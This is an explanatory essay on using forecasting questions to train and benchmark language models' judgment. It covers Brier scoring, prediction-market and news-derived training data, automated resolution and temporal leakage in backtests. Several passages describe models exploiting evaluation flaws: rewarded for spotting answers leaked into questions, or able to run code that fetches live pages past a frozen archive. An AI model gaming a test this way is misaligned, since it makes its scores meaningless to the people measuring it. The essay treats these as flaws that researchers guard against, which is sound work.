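# Forecasting as a way to train and supervise judgment under uncertainty

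## Why use forecasting to train and test judgment?

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events by weighing whatever evidence is available, including news reports, historical precedent, expert knowledge and rough arithmetic. People use it for wars, elections and other events where past data are too sparse, or conditions have changed too much, for a statistical model. Since about 2022, AI researchers have increasingly applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to measure how well a model judges uncertain situations and to train it to judge them better.

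Both aims run into a problem of supervision. Training a model requires some way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A computer can check a sum or test whether code works, but there is no answer key for an assessment of a rival state's intentions or of the risk that a new banking rule backfires. Human graders can mark such answers, but their marks will depend partly on how persuasive each answer sounds.

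In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock imagines a television producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup and tells a story to support it. The other lists opposing forces and concludes that probably not much will change. Tetlock thinks the confident expert would obviously get on air, though he says such experts are, on average, clearly worse forecasters. If the people who grade language models have similar preferences to the producer, training on their grades will produce a model that sounds like the confident expert.

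Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, saw a way around this for at least some questions. A forecast is hard to make and hard to assess when it is made, but easy to mark once the outcome is known. They contrasted this with open problems in philosophy and fundamental science, where people might struggle to recognise a better answer even when shown one.

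### One question, from wording to score

In March 2025 a public forecasting platform posted the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *When will a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict* (2025), which asked forecasters in which period, if any, a truce would begin. A forecasting question of this type comes with written rules for deciding the answer and a date by which somebody will decide it. Here, both governments had to declare the agreement in effect, so one that was signed but not yet implemented would not count. The agreement also had to prohibit offensive operations across all Russian and Ukrainian territory, which excluded a truce for humanitarian corridors. The ceasefire did not have to last. The deadline was midnight at the start of 1 January 2026, Ukraine time.

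This level of detail is meant to prevent ambiguity. In *Will Ukraine and Russia agree to a ceasefire before 1 October 2025?*, dante (2025), a question writer on the same platform, at first wanted to require that the ceasefire hold for 30 days. Forecasters reviewing the draft asked whether a 10 percent reduction in fighting would be enough, and what would happen if each side accused the other of a breach or if only one side said the truce was over. dante dropped the clause. Good Judgment Open, another platform, avoided this problem in *In the current conflict in Ukraine, when will Russia and Ukraine announce a ceasefire* (2024) by asking only about intended duration, but it still had to publish two clarifying notes while forecasts were coming in.

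With the rules settled, forecasters state probabilities and wait. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the task for a yes-or-no event as

P(Z = 1 | I_t), with t < τ

where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, I_t is the information available before the forecast date t, and τ is the date of resolution, the recording of the actual outcome. The condition t < τ matters most. Whoever makes the forecast has to make it without seeing Z.

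The ceasefire question ran simultaneously on RAND's own platform, the US-based Metaculus, and Glimt, which belongs to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) published each platform's crowd forecast, which combines the forecasts of everyone taking part, on two dates that spring. Forecasters were choosing among several periods, but these can be combined into one yes-or-no question about whether a ceasefire would take effect before 2026. The platform recorded the answer as no on 2 January 2026.

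That answer allows a score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. It is also a score on which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Applied to the three crowds, it gives:

| Crowd | Chance of a ceasefire before 2026, on 31 March | Brier score | Chance on 8 May | Brier score |
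|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 39% | 0.15 | 28% | 0.08 |
| Glimt | 44% | 0.19 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Metaculus | 74% | 0.55 | 53% | 0.28 |

By the time the question closed, RAND's crowd forecast had fallen to 2 percent, for a score of 0.0004. The scores don't depend on anyone's prose style. They are also weak evidence of who had the better judgment in March, when Ukraine had just accepted an American proposal for a 30-day truce and only 47 people had answered on Metaculus.

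Over many questions, scores start to reflect two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster can have one ability without the other. If one in ten questions in a set resolves yes, a forecaster who answers every question with that base rate, 10 percent, has perfect calibration and no discrimination, and earns an average Brier score of 0.09.

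Language models have this problem too. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found that models guessed most events were unlikely to occur, which tends to be true of the questions people ask and takes no skill to notice. Simply predicting "no change" would have beaten all three crowds on the ceasefire. Because a Brier score means little by itself, researchers usually compare a model's score with a crowd's on the same questions.

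### From political experts to language models

Tetlock began running forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s. His best-known study followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about two decades. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* put the total at more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) counted 28,000 forecasts. The counts presumably differ because many questions had several possible answers, each with its own probability. The main finding was that the experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90 percent sure of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time.

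The Brier score can measure the effect of that overconfidence. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, which averages 0.25 for events that happen 70 percent of the time. Saying 50 percent to everything gets the same score, so on those questions the experts' overconfidence cancelled out all the value of what they knew. Saying 70 percent would have improved the average to 0.21.

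Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of geopolitical events. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from all over the world and won every year. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023), a review by members of the project, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues credit training in probabilistic reasoning, which improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent a year; teams of 10 to 15, whose members beat people working alone; and elite teams made up of the most accurate 2 percent of each year's forecasters, the superforecasters. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), Tetlock and his co-authors analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events and found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent over time.

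Some people are reliably better at forecasting than others, and people can apparently learn to do it better, though the evidence for this is weaker. Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the first two years of the tournament in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025), and reported that the benefits of teams and training shrank, vanished or in some cases reversed once they controlled for other variables. Participants had been free to choose which questions to answer and when. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers summarises the objection that some of them may have looked better than they were by picking easier questions. The reanalysis also makes it harder to say what superforecasters are good at, because habits of strategic answering helped to distinguish them from other forecasters.

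An experimenter can remove that confusion by using a language model, which will answer every question on the list on whatever date the experimenter chooses.

Zou and colleagues built Autocast, the first large test of this kind on tournament questions. It had 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments and more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date, so that a model could read only what a forecaster might have read at the time. The best model got 65 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and 92 percent for the human crowd's last forecast before each question closed.

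Two years later Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, got much closer to the crowd's accuracy. They tested their models only on questions that opened after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data is supposed to end, though later information can still leak in. On their own, most models scored about as badly as someone who always says 50 percent. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, compared with the crowd's 0.149. The researchers then built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news, summarised it, reasoned about both sides of the question and averaged six forecasts. This system scored 0.179.

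Part of that gain came from training on outcomes. The researchers generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning about questions that had already resolved, kept the 13,253 that had beaten the crowd's score without straying too far from its forecast, and trained GPT-4 to imitate 6,000 of the most recent ones. Reinforcement learning from outcomes, which later work uses, is more direct: the model produces several answers to a question, a formula scores each against what happened, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In the 2024 system, most of the improvement came from reading the news. Without the training, the score worsened only from 0.179 to 0.186. Without the news as well, it worsened to 0.206, about the same as the unaided model's score.

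Both results are now history, and models have improved a great deal since.

### What forecasting offers, and where it runs out

Forecasting is a good way to train and test judgment because forecasts are graded against what happens, so persuasive writing doesn't improve the score. Nobody yet knows the answer to a live question, not even the person who wrote it, so the answer can't be memorised. Forecasting also requires many of the same skills as strategic assessment. To answer a question about a ceasefire, for example, a forecaster has to find relevant precedents, discount propaganda, notice what would have to happen first, and decide how much all of this should change the probability.

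Models can also practise on past events whose outcomes people already know. For example, a model trained only on text from 1980 or earlier could estimate the chance of a Soviet collapse. Zou and colleagues point out that nobody today can practise this way, because everybody knows what happened.

There are many forecasting questions, but fewer usable ones than the raw counts suggest. Halawi and colleagues collected 48,754 questions from five platforms, but had only 5,516 left after they limited the set to yes-or-no questions and removed those that were ill-defined, too personal or rarely forecast. Grading is also not always fully objective. Mellers and colleagues mention that in 2023 analysts were still arguing over whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria amounted to a cessation of hostilities.

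Better question-writing can help with those problems. Three others are built in.

One problem is noise, because each question has only one outcome. As Mellers and colleagues write, "History only unfolds once." If an event has a true probability of 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 will score better in the long run than one who says 90. But seven times in ten the event happens, and the overconfident forecaster gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.09. It takes a large number of questions to tell which forecaster is better, and a model that learns from a handful of outcomes may well learn the wrong lesson.

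Another difficulty is the wait for questions to resolve. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, say this delay is why forecasting is hard to evaluate. Halawi and colleagues' questions took 42 days to resolve on average, and the ceasefire question took more than nine months. About half of the Autocast questions had not resolved when Zou and colleagues published, and some concerned events decades away. Researchers can avoid the wait by testing models on events that are already over, but they then have to keep the outcomes hidden from the models.

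I think the third limit, coverage, is the most serious for anyone who cares about judgment more broadly, because we can only grade judgments against outcomes when the question resolves.

The three platforms ran a companion to the ceasefire question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *If a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict goes* (2025), about how many days a truce would last once it began. This may well have been the more useful question for a government deciding whether to back a truce. On 8 May, Glimt's forecasters gave a 69 percent chance that a ceasefire, if one began, would collapse within 30 days, while those on Metaculus gave 33 percent. The question was void if no ceasefire took effect in 2025. None did, so there is no way to tell which crowd was closer.

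Much of what decision-makers want to know can't readily be checked against outcomes. Mellers and colleagues observe that the evidence for policy decisions often comes from conjecture about what would have happened under different circumstances. We never find out whether such conjectures are right. Other questions concern outcomes too far off to be useful for training, or depend on what a government ought to value.

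It is unclear whether a model that has learned to weigh evidence about ceasefires and elections will weigh it just as well on questions that never resolve. Tetlock's experts give some reason for doubt. He told Knowledge at Wharton that they were very good at posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but not very good at forecasting. If people can have those abilities without being good at forecasting, the skills may be separate in a model too, and training on forecasts might improve its forecasting without improving the others.

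## Where do enough resolved questions come from?

Testing whether forecasting practice improves a model's judgment requires many resolved questions. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, the forecasting company FutureSearch's summary of its own research, estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions. Training usually takes more, and people don't write questions fast enough to meet that need. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had only about 2,100 to work with in *Do Your Own Research*.

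Resolved questions also go out of date. A past event can be used for forecasting practice only if it resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, so each new generation of models makes a batch of old questions useless. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, suggest using older events that models remember poorly. For example, a model may know two research papers without remembering which one's idea did better on a benchmark. They also suggest writing fake news reports that lead to the opposite of what happened, such as the failure of a rocket launch that succeeded, so that the model has to reason from the reports. Whether practice on such material would improve real forecasting is an open question.

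### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. These markets were an obvious source of training data because their questions come with rules, a deadline and a running crowd forecast. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets.

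People write market questions about what they like to bet on, so a model could get very good at answering them without learning anything about other subjects, such as ceasefires. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that markets overrepresent American politics, economics and sport. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) adds that each platform leans heavily towards a different subject: cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket, sport on Kalshi, technology on Metaculus, and users' personal lives on Manifold. The Polymarket questions that Turtel and colleagues held back for testing included whether Southampton would win on 25 February and whether London's high on 16 February would be 37 to 38°F. When language models traded on real markets in *Prediction Arena* (2026), weather made up 71 to 97 percent of each model's settled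 contracts, because short-lived temperature contracts settle so often.

Most market questions also have yes-or-no answers. As Chandak and colleagues point out, a model that reasons badly can still guess these right about half the time, and training will then reinforce the bad reasoning. A lucky guess is much less likely on an open-ended question, such as who will be Ukraine's next prime minister. Yes-or-no questions are still worth including, though. When the same researchers trained a model only on open-ended questions, it got no better at yes-or-no ones, so they added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to their final training set.

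### Training on the outcome or on the price

A market gives researchers two possible answers to train on: what happened, and what traders thought the chances were.

Outcomes are noisy, and Levy (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that the right forecast never earns the top reward. If a model forecasts a one-in-six chance that a die will land on six, it scores worse than a forecast of zero on most rolls and worse than a forecast of 100 percent on the rest.

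Lee and colleagues describe what the model ought to learn as a hidden probability. In December 2023, someone asks whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight before June. A preliminary test in February will go well with probability π. The flight will then succeed with probability β if the test went well and α if it didn't, so the hidden probability in December is

P = (1 − π)α + πβ

If π is 0.7, β is 0.9 and α is 0.3, P is 0.72. Nobody can observe P. The outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, is a noisy signal of it, and the market price is a smoother signal that may be biased.

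Suppose that traders consistently price such flights 10 percentage points too low. The price is still a better estimate of the true probability than a single outcome is, with a squared error of 0.01 against an average of 0.20. But averaging over many flights reduces the noise in outcomes without reducing the traders' bias. With about 20 similar flights, the average outcome would be as accurate as the price, and with more it would be better. If the bias were only 3.5 points, matching the price's accuracy would take about 165 flights. This is why Lee and colleagues favour using prices for rare events, such as presidential elections, and using outcomes when there are many similar cases.

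Real prices seem to have biases of about this size. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) reports that Polymarket overestimated the probability of Russian territorial capture by 3.5 percentage points across 65 markets. But only three of those markets resolved yes, so two more captures might have erased most of the gap.

Levy tested the two targets on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, he rewarded the model for getting close to the right answer. In the other, he treated the answer as a probability, so that 60 became a 60 percent chance, and flipped a coin with that weighting. He then rewarded the model for getting close to 100 or 0, depending on how the coin landed. The first version got about 75 percent of the answers right. The coin-flip version averaged about 65 percent, no better than a model he had rewarded only for correct formatting. When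 he trained on real outcomes from Manifold and Metaculus, his models ended up answering 50 percent to every question.

So he switched to training on the prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest markets, and his models improved. But he measured the improvement by how close their forecasts came to those same prices. His result therefore shows that a model can learn to match a market, but not that it forecasts better than one trained on outcomes. In a note added in 2026, he also says that a flaw in his reward calculation weakens his results from training on outcomes. Turtel and colleagues successfully trained on outcomes, using 10,000 questions.

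Training a model to match market prices also limits how accurate it can become. On Turtel and colleagues' 1,265 test questions, Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151, better than any model they tried. A model that reproduced those prices perfectly would also score 0.151. Halawi and colleagues compromised by accepting forecasts between the price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market price was 60 percent and the event happened, they accepted any forecast from 60 to 75 percent.

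None of this helps with events that nobody trades on, so researchers have to use the outcomes of those events and find the questions elsewhere.

### Turning old news into questions

News outlets report far more outcomes than markets trade on. Chandak and colleagues built an automated pipeline that writes questions about events already reported in the news, and used it to produce the OpenForesight training set. They started with articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and the *Irish Times*, all from a public archive that stores fixed monthly snapshots.

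For each article, a language model (DeepSeek-v3) wrote three candidate questions, each with background, rules for resolution, and a short answer copied word for word from the article. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked that the article supported the answer, that the question was forward-looking, and that its answer was definite and known by the publication date. If several questions from one article passed, it kept the best. It also checked the selected questions for hints that gave away the answer, and rewrote or rejected the questions that had them. Over 40 percent of the selected questions had contained the answer outright. Finally, the researchers dropped questions with unsuitable answers, mainly numbers, and those that resolved before 2024.

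| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Articles | 248,321 |
| Candidate questions | 744,963 |
| Passed the validity check | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers removed | 150,500 |
| Unsuitable answer types removed | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Only 7 percent of the candidates remained, but that is about five times as many questions as Turtel and colleagues took from Polymarket. The method also works on newer articles when a training set becomes outdated. *AlphaBet* (2026) repeated it on news from August 2025 to February 2026 and trained on exactly the same number of questions, presumably to keep the comparison fair.

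As a quality check, Chandak and colleagues gave another model each question along with its source article, and it answered 95 percent correctly. This shows that the articles contain the answers, but not that the questions were worth asking. For example, one sample question asks which African country will host the G20 summit in November 2025, and its background section mentions that South Africa already holds the G20 presidency. Another question, generated by the same method for a validation set, asks to which agency drivers in Northern Ireland will apply for a replacement licence. With stricter filtering, *FutureSim* (2026) got just 330 questions out of more than 10,000 articles.

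### Writing the question first

The alternative is to write questions before anyone knows the answer and then wait. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues did this at FutureSearch in the autumn of 2025 (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). They started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, along with revenue forecasts for the 500 companies in a US stock index. Language models with web access turned these into 14,073 questions about events due by the end of December. Other models graded each question on quality, clarity and how easily a machine could resolve it. Keeping only the questions with top marks on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499.

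In January 2026, three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up what had happened. They disagreed on 131 questions, and on those a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, also voted. An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. At that rate, the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

The expert thought that three of the 100 questions should have been voided and that the automated resolver had got four wrong. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96 percent of their questions are sound and that the resolver is right about 95 percent of the time. With a sample of only 100, the resolver's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.8 percent, and the share of unsound questions anywhere from 1.1 to 8.4 percent. Metaculus voids about 8 percent of its questions, which is within that second range, so the claim that the system does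 better than Metaculus is premature.

An error rate of 5 percent sounds tolerable, but it does a lot of damage to a confident forecaster. Take someone who says 95 percent about events that really do happen 95 percent of the time. With perfect resolution, their average Brier score is

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

If the resolver records the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, whichever way the event went, the share of events recorded as having happened falls to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The score becomes

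0.905 × 0.05² + 0.095 × 0.95² = 0.088

This score is almost twice as bad, though the forecaster has done nothing wrong. A less accurate forecaster who said 90 percent would now score better, at 0.086. More generally, an error rate of e adds e(2p − 1)² to the score of someone who correctly says p. The added penalty is zero at 50 percent and largest near 0 or 100, so a model trained on these resolutions will learn to be less confident than it should be.

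The actual effect was probably smaller, because only two of the four errors swapped a yes and a no. The other two were questions that should have been voided. If 2 percent of answers were swapped, the score would rise to 0.064.

### Skipping the wait

Bosse and colleagues' method takes months. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoid the wait by using past news. They choose a cutoff date and have a question written using only news published up to then. The model in training also sees only this earlier news. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, reads the later news and records the outcome.

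*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) adopts the method and gives the example of whether the Trump administration would announce before 1 March 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50 percent tariffs on Indian imports. The forecaster gets articles published up to 15 January, and the resolver gets later ones.

Because the question is written from the earlier news, it can be about something that never happened. Turtel and colleagues made 5,620 yes-or-no questions this way and used 5,120 of them for training. The resolver never sees the forecasts, so a model can't improve its score by writing persuasively. Turtel and colleagues conclude that resolution errors only add noise.

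But the resolver's errors may all be in the same direction. If it tends to answer no whenever it can't find a report, the model will learn to predict whether an event gets reported, which isn't quite the same as whether it happens. Discarding examples that the resolver can't settle with confidence, as the paper does, probably reduces this bias, but it also skews the training set towards events that journalists covered well.

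### What the news leaves out

Every method that relies on news has this tilt to some degree, and it is worst when the question comes from an article about the outcome. Newspapers rarely report that a coup did not happen. Another question generated with Chandak and colleagues' method asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, which presupposes that somebody will be. A model can practise on thousands of questions like this and rarely have to judge whether anything will happen at all, which is often what a government most needs to know.

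Questions written in advance do include events that never happen, and about 71 percent of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved no. But it is hard to prove that something didn't happen. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence that there wasn't one. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the US Treasury didn't add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, a question the Gemini agents got wrong.

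Slow change is also hard to capture, because it doesn't happen on a particular date. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will follow through within three months almost always resolve no. Those answers are correct, but they don't distinguish a plan that is progressing from one that has been abandoned. Public databases can help because they track things like prices and disease rates whether or not anyone writes about them. Lee and colleagues think these databases could yield hundreds of thousands of questions. But many economic series rise and fall together, so a thousand questions from a boom year may teach a model little beyond the fact that the economy was doing well.

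Newspapers also report some things late, especially scientific breakthroughs. If a discovery comes out in March and the article used to write the question appears in May, the recorded resolution date may be two months too late, and a model with access to April's news can read the answer there. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the true dates, then checked the questions by hand. They left the training set's dates mostly unchanged because correcting 52,183 of them would have cost too much.

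## How does knowledge of the future leak into backtests and training?

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. One source is a resolution date recorded too late, as with those scientific discoveries.

Researchers rely on backtests, which use events that have already resolved and limit the forecaster to information from before a chosen date. Asking only about future events would prevent leaks, but researchers would have to wait for every result, and a model in training might be obsolete before its outcomes arrived. Systems tested at different times would also answer different questions, which makes their scores hard to compare, as Wang, Wang and Deng point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026).

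A leak can easily be larger than the improvement a backtest is meant to detect. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave the language model gpt-oss-120b web pages about 93 questions from 2025. Its average Brier score was 0.242 when the pages contained nothing from after the forecast date, and improved to 0.108 when they contained strong hints or the answer itself. For comparison, Halawi and colleagues' whole system improved on GPT-4's unaided score by 0.029. The 93 questions were a bad case because the researchers chose ones where a search had turned up the answer.

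Leaks cause a different problem in training, where the model earns rewards for spotting the leaked answer. That skill is useless on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

### Questions that reveal their own answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher included the question in a 2025 backtest because it had resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved as no. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

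*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found questions in real datasets whose answers could be inferred from the fact that they had already resolved. Halawi and colleagues, for example, included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Their collection period ended in January 2024, and the question could have resolved by then only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8 percent of their questions had this flaw, as did at least 10 percent of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues. If forecasts made without this clue have an average score of 0.2, getting 3.8 percent of questions exactly right improves the score by less than 0.008, while getting 10 percent right improves it by 0.02. The remedy is to keep only questions for which the researcher could have confirmed any of the possible answers by the date of the test. This rules out most questions with distant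 deadlines.

The wording of a question can also reveal its answer, especially if someone wrote it after the event. The same paper cites a question from a dataset built from news reports, which asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. Someone would probably think to ask this only after a body had been found there. Even weak classifiers got more than 80 percent of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right by using such shortcuts.

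Wang and colleagues try to keep knowledge of outcomes out of their questions by setting some thresholds with a fixed rule and older data. For example, one question asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6 percent, which was the first estimate for the previous quarter. A threshold set this way carries no information about the result. The method works for regular statistical releases but not for one-off events. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote some questions with the outcomes visible.

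The most direct evidence that leaks harm training comes from Chandak and colleagues. Many of their questions originally gave away the answer, and a model trained without removing those leaks got worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Removing the leaks fixed this, but without the other quality filters the model needed three times as much data and computing power to perform as well as it did with them. Rewriting and rejecting questions removed about 90 percent of the leaks, and an exact text search then caught any remaining copies of the answer. That search can't catch paraphrases, so some hints probably survived.

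### Searching the web as it was

The obvious way to let a model look things up in a backtest is to set a date limit on an ordinary search engine. El Lahib and colleagues tested this on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, they collected about 100 pages from Google and from DuckDuckGo, asking for results from before the question opened. They then had gpt-oss-120b grade each page for leaks from 0 to 4.

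A third of the pages contained information from after the date limit. On Google, 71 percent of questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41 percent had a page that directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 percent. The grader matched human labels on 76 percent of a sample of 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Even allowing for some grading errors, date limits on these search engines clearly fail to keep out later information.

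The researchers found four ways for later information to get in:

- Website owners update old pages. For a question about whether North Korea would launch an intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned a missile database from 2017 that now listed launches through 2023.
- New material appears around old articles. A 2016 article about North Korea had a "related articles" box with a snippet about a launch in December 2023.
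- Omissions can be informative. A CNN timeline of American conflict with Iran ran from 1951 to 2025 without mentioning a war, which settles whether there was one by 2024.
- Dates on pages can be wrong. One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

Leakage is more common for older questions because pages have had longer to change. For questions from 2021 and 2022, over 46 percent of the pages contained later information, compared with about 27 percent for questions from 2025.

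These results cast some doubt on earlier work. El Lahib and colleagues include Halawi and colleagues among the researchers who relied on search filters or reported publication dates. Most of the improvement in Halawi and colleagues' system came from reading the news, so some of it could have been due to leakage. In the 2025 test, leak-free pages barely improved the model's score, from 0.244 without any pages to 0.242 with them.

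Search rankings can leak knowledge of the future even if every page is old and unedited. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "wuhan", restricted to before December 2018, that prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology in its results. A search for "jan 6" from before 2020 returned an article about how the Electoral College works, although the date became strongly associated with American politics only in January 2021, when rioters stormed the US Capitol. The leak comes from which pages the search engine chooses, so checking each page won't remove it. The paper suggests using simpler search methods, or older ones that nobody has trained on later data.

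### Filtering pages or freezing them

One response to these leaks is to use the live web but inspect every page before the forecaster reads it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) limits searches by date and uses a language model to check the results for leaks. It also sets date limits on the forecaster's other tools and blocks sites that reveal how the question resolved, such as the question's own page on a prediction market.

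A filter can find leaks more easily if it has the answer, as it does in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026). For a question about a football match between Coventry and Leicester, dated 17 January 2026, the filter removed a result headed "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" and an interview from two days later. But Wang and colleagues note that it also removed a genuine prediction of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction matched the outcome. If a filter removes correct predictions and leaves wrong ones, the remaining evidence will point away from the truth. A model trained on such evidence might even learn to predict the opposite of what it reads.

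Wang and colleagues therefore don't show the question or the answer to their filter, a language model that checks only whether a page's text was public before the forecast date. The filter withheld 16 percent of the 302,561 pages it checked, including some harmless ones whose dates were unclear. When the researchers reran it on 3,087 pages with more careful reasoning, it flagged 14 pages it had previously passed, about 0.5 percent of the sample, as containing later information.

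Even at that rate, leaks can be common because each forecast involved many pages. Eight models answered 287 questions, so the filter checked about 130 pages per forecast. If the sample is typical, an average of more than one leaking page got through for every two forecasts. Most of those pages probably had no bearing on the question. Search also improved all eight models' scores when they could use only a frozen archive, so leaks from the live web can't explain all of the benefit.

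Frozen archives are the main alternative to filtering. CC-News, the public archive that Chandak and colleagues used, stores news pages as they looked when its crawler visited them, so the stored copies don't include later edits. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 18.8 million CC-News articles with 1,568 resolved Polymarket events in a replayable environment. A model forecasts each event as of several past dates, and for each date its search tool returns only articles dated up to then. Any number of models can repeat the exercise under the same conditions, and researchers can score them immediately.

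Even a frozen archive can leak later information if its articles are misdated. Ye and colleagues date articles by the publication or modification date in each page's code, and use the crawler's date only if there isn't one. If an editor updated an article after its stated date but before the crawler captured it, the archived text includes the update but carries the earlier date. Wang and colleagues avoid this by always using the crawler's date, since a page captured before the forecast date must have been public by then. However, this method also excludes some articles that were already public, so an article published on 29 June but captured on 2 July is missing from a test with a forecast date of 1 July.

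A time buffer gives some protection against wrong dates. Ye and colleagues stop forecasting two days before each market closes and screen the content for leaked outcomes. Chandak and colleagues cut off the news a month before the recorded resolution date, but that still isn't enough for a discovery that the source article reported two months late. A longer buffer would catch more of these cases, but the model would lose the most useful news and get less practice at updating a forecast as an event approaches.

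FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future* benchmarks instead collect pages while each question is still open, so the pages can't contain the outcome. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach, and *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. But somebody has to plan the collection in advance and repeat it for models with later training data. The search tool also orders the pages by Google's current rankings, so the "wuhan" problem remains. Wang and colleagues' archive search avoids this problem by using word statistics from documents before the forecast date, but their live web searches still depend on a modern search engine.

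Archives also have gaps. Chandak and colleagues mention that major news sources, including Reuters and the Associated Press, have blocked the crawler. Every model that Ye and colleagues tested did worse than the market, but the traders could read sources missing from the archive, so part of the difference may be due to the archive rather than the models' judgment.

Finally, a frozen archive does not prevent leaks if the model can get around it. Many forecasting agents can write and run code, which they could use to fetch a live web page. *FutureSim* replays 88 days of news. It disables web search and download commands, and lets the agent read only its own workspace and articles up to the simulated date.

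### What the model already remembers

None of these measures helps if the model learned the outcome in training. Researchers usually deal with this by asking only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, but a model may know about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When told that its cutoff was November, it correctly answered 15 November. This suggests that it had learned about the meeting in training, but it may have guessed the date, since by October people were already discussing a visit.

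A cutoff can be wrong for ordinary reasons. It may cover only the main body of training text, and not the human feedback that a company later collects to refine the model. Companies also add recent facts to the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, though the model's cutoff was November 2024.

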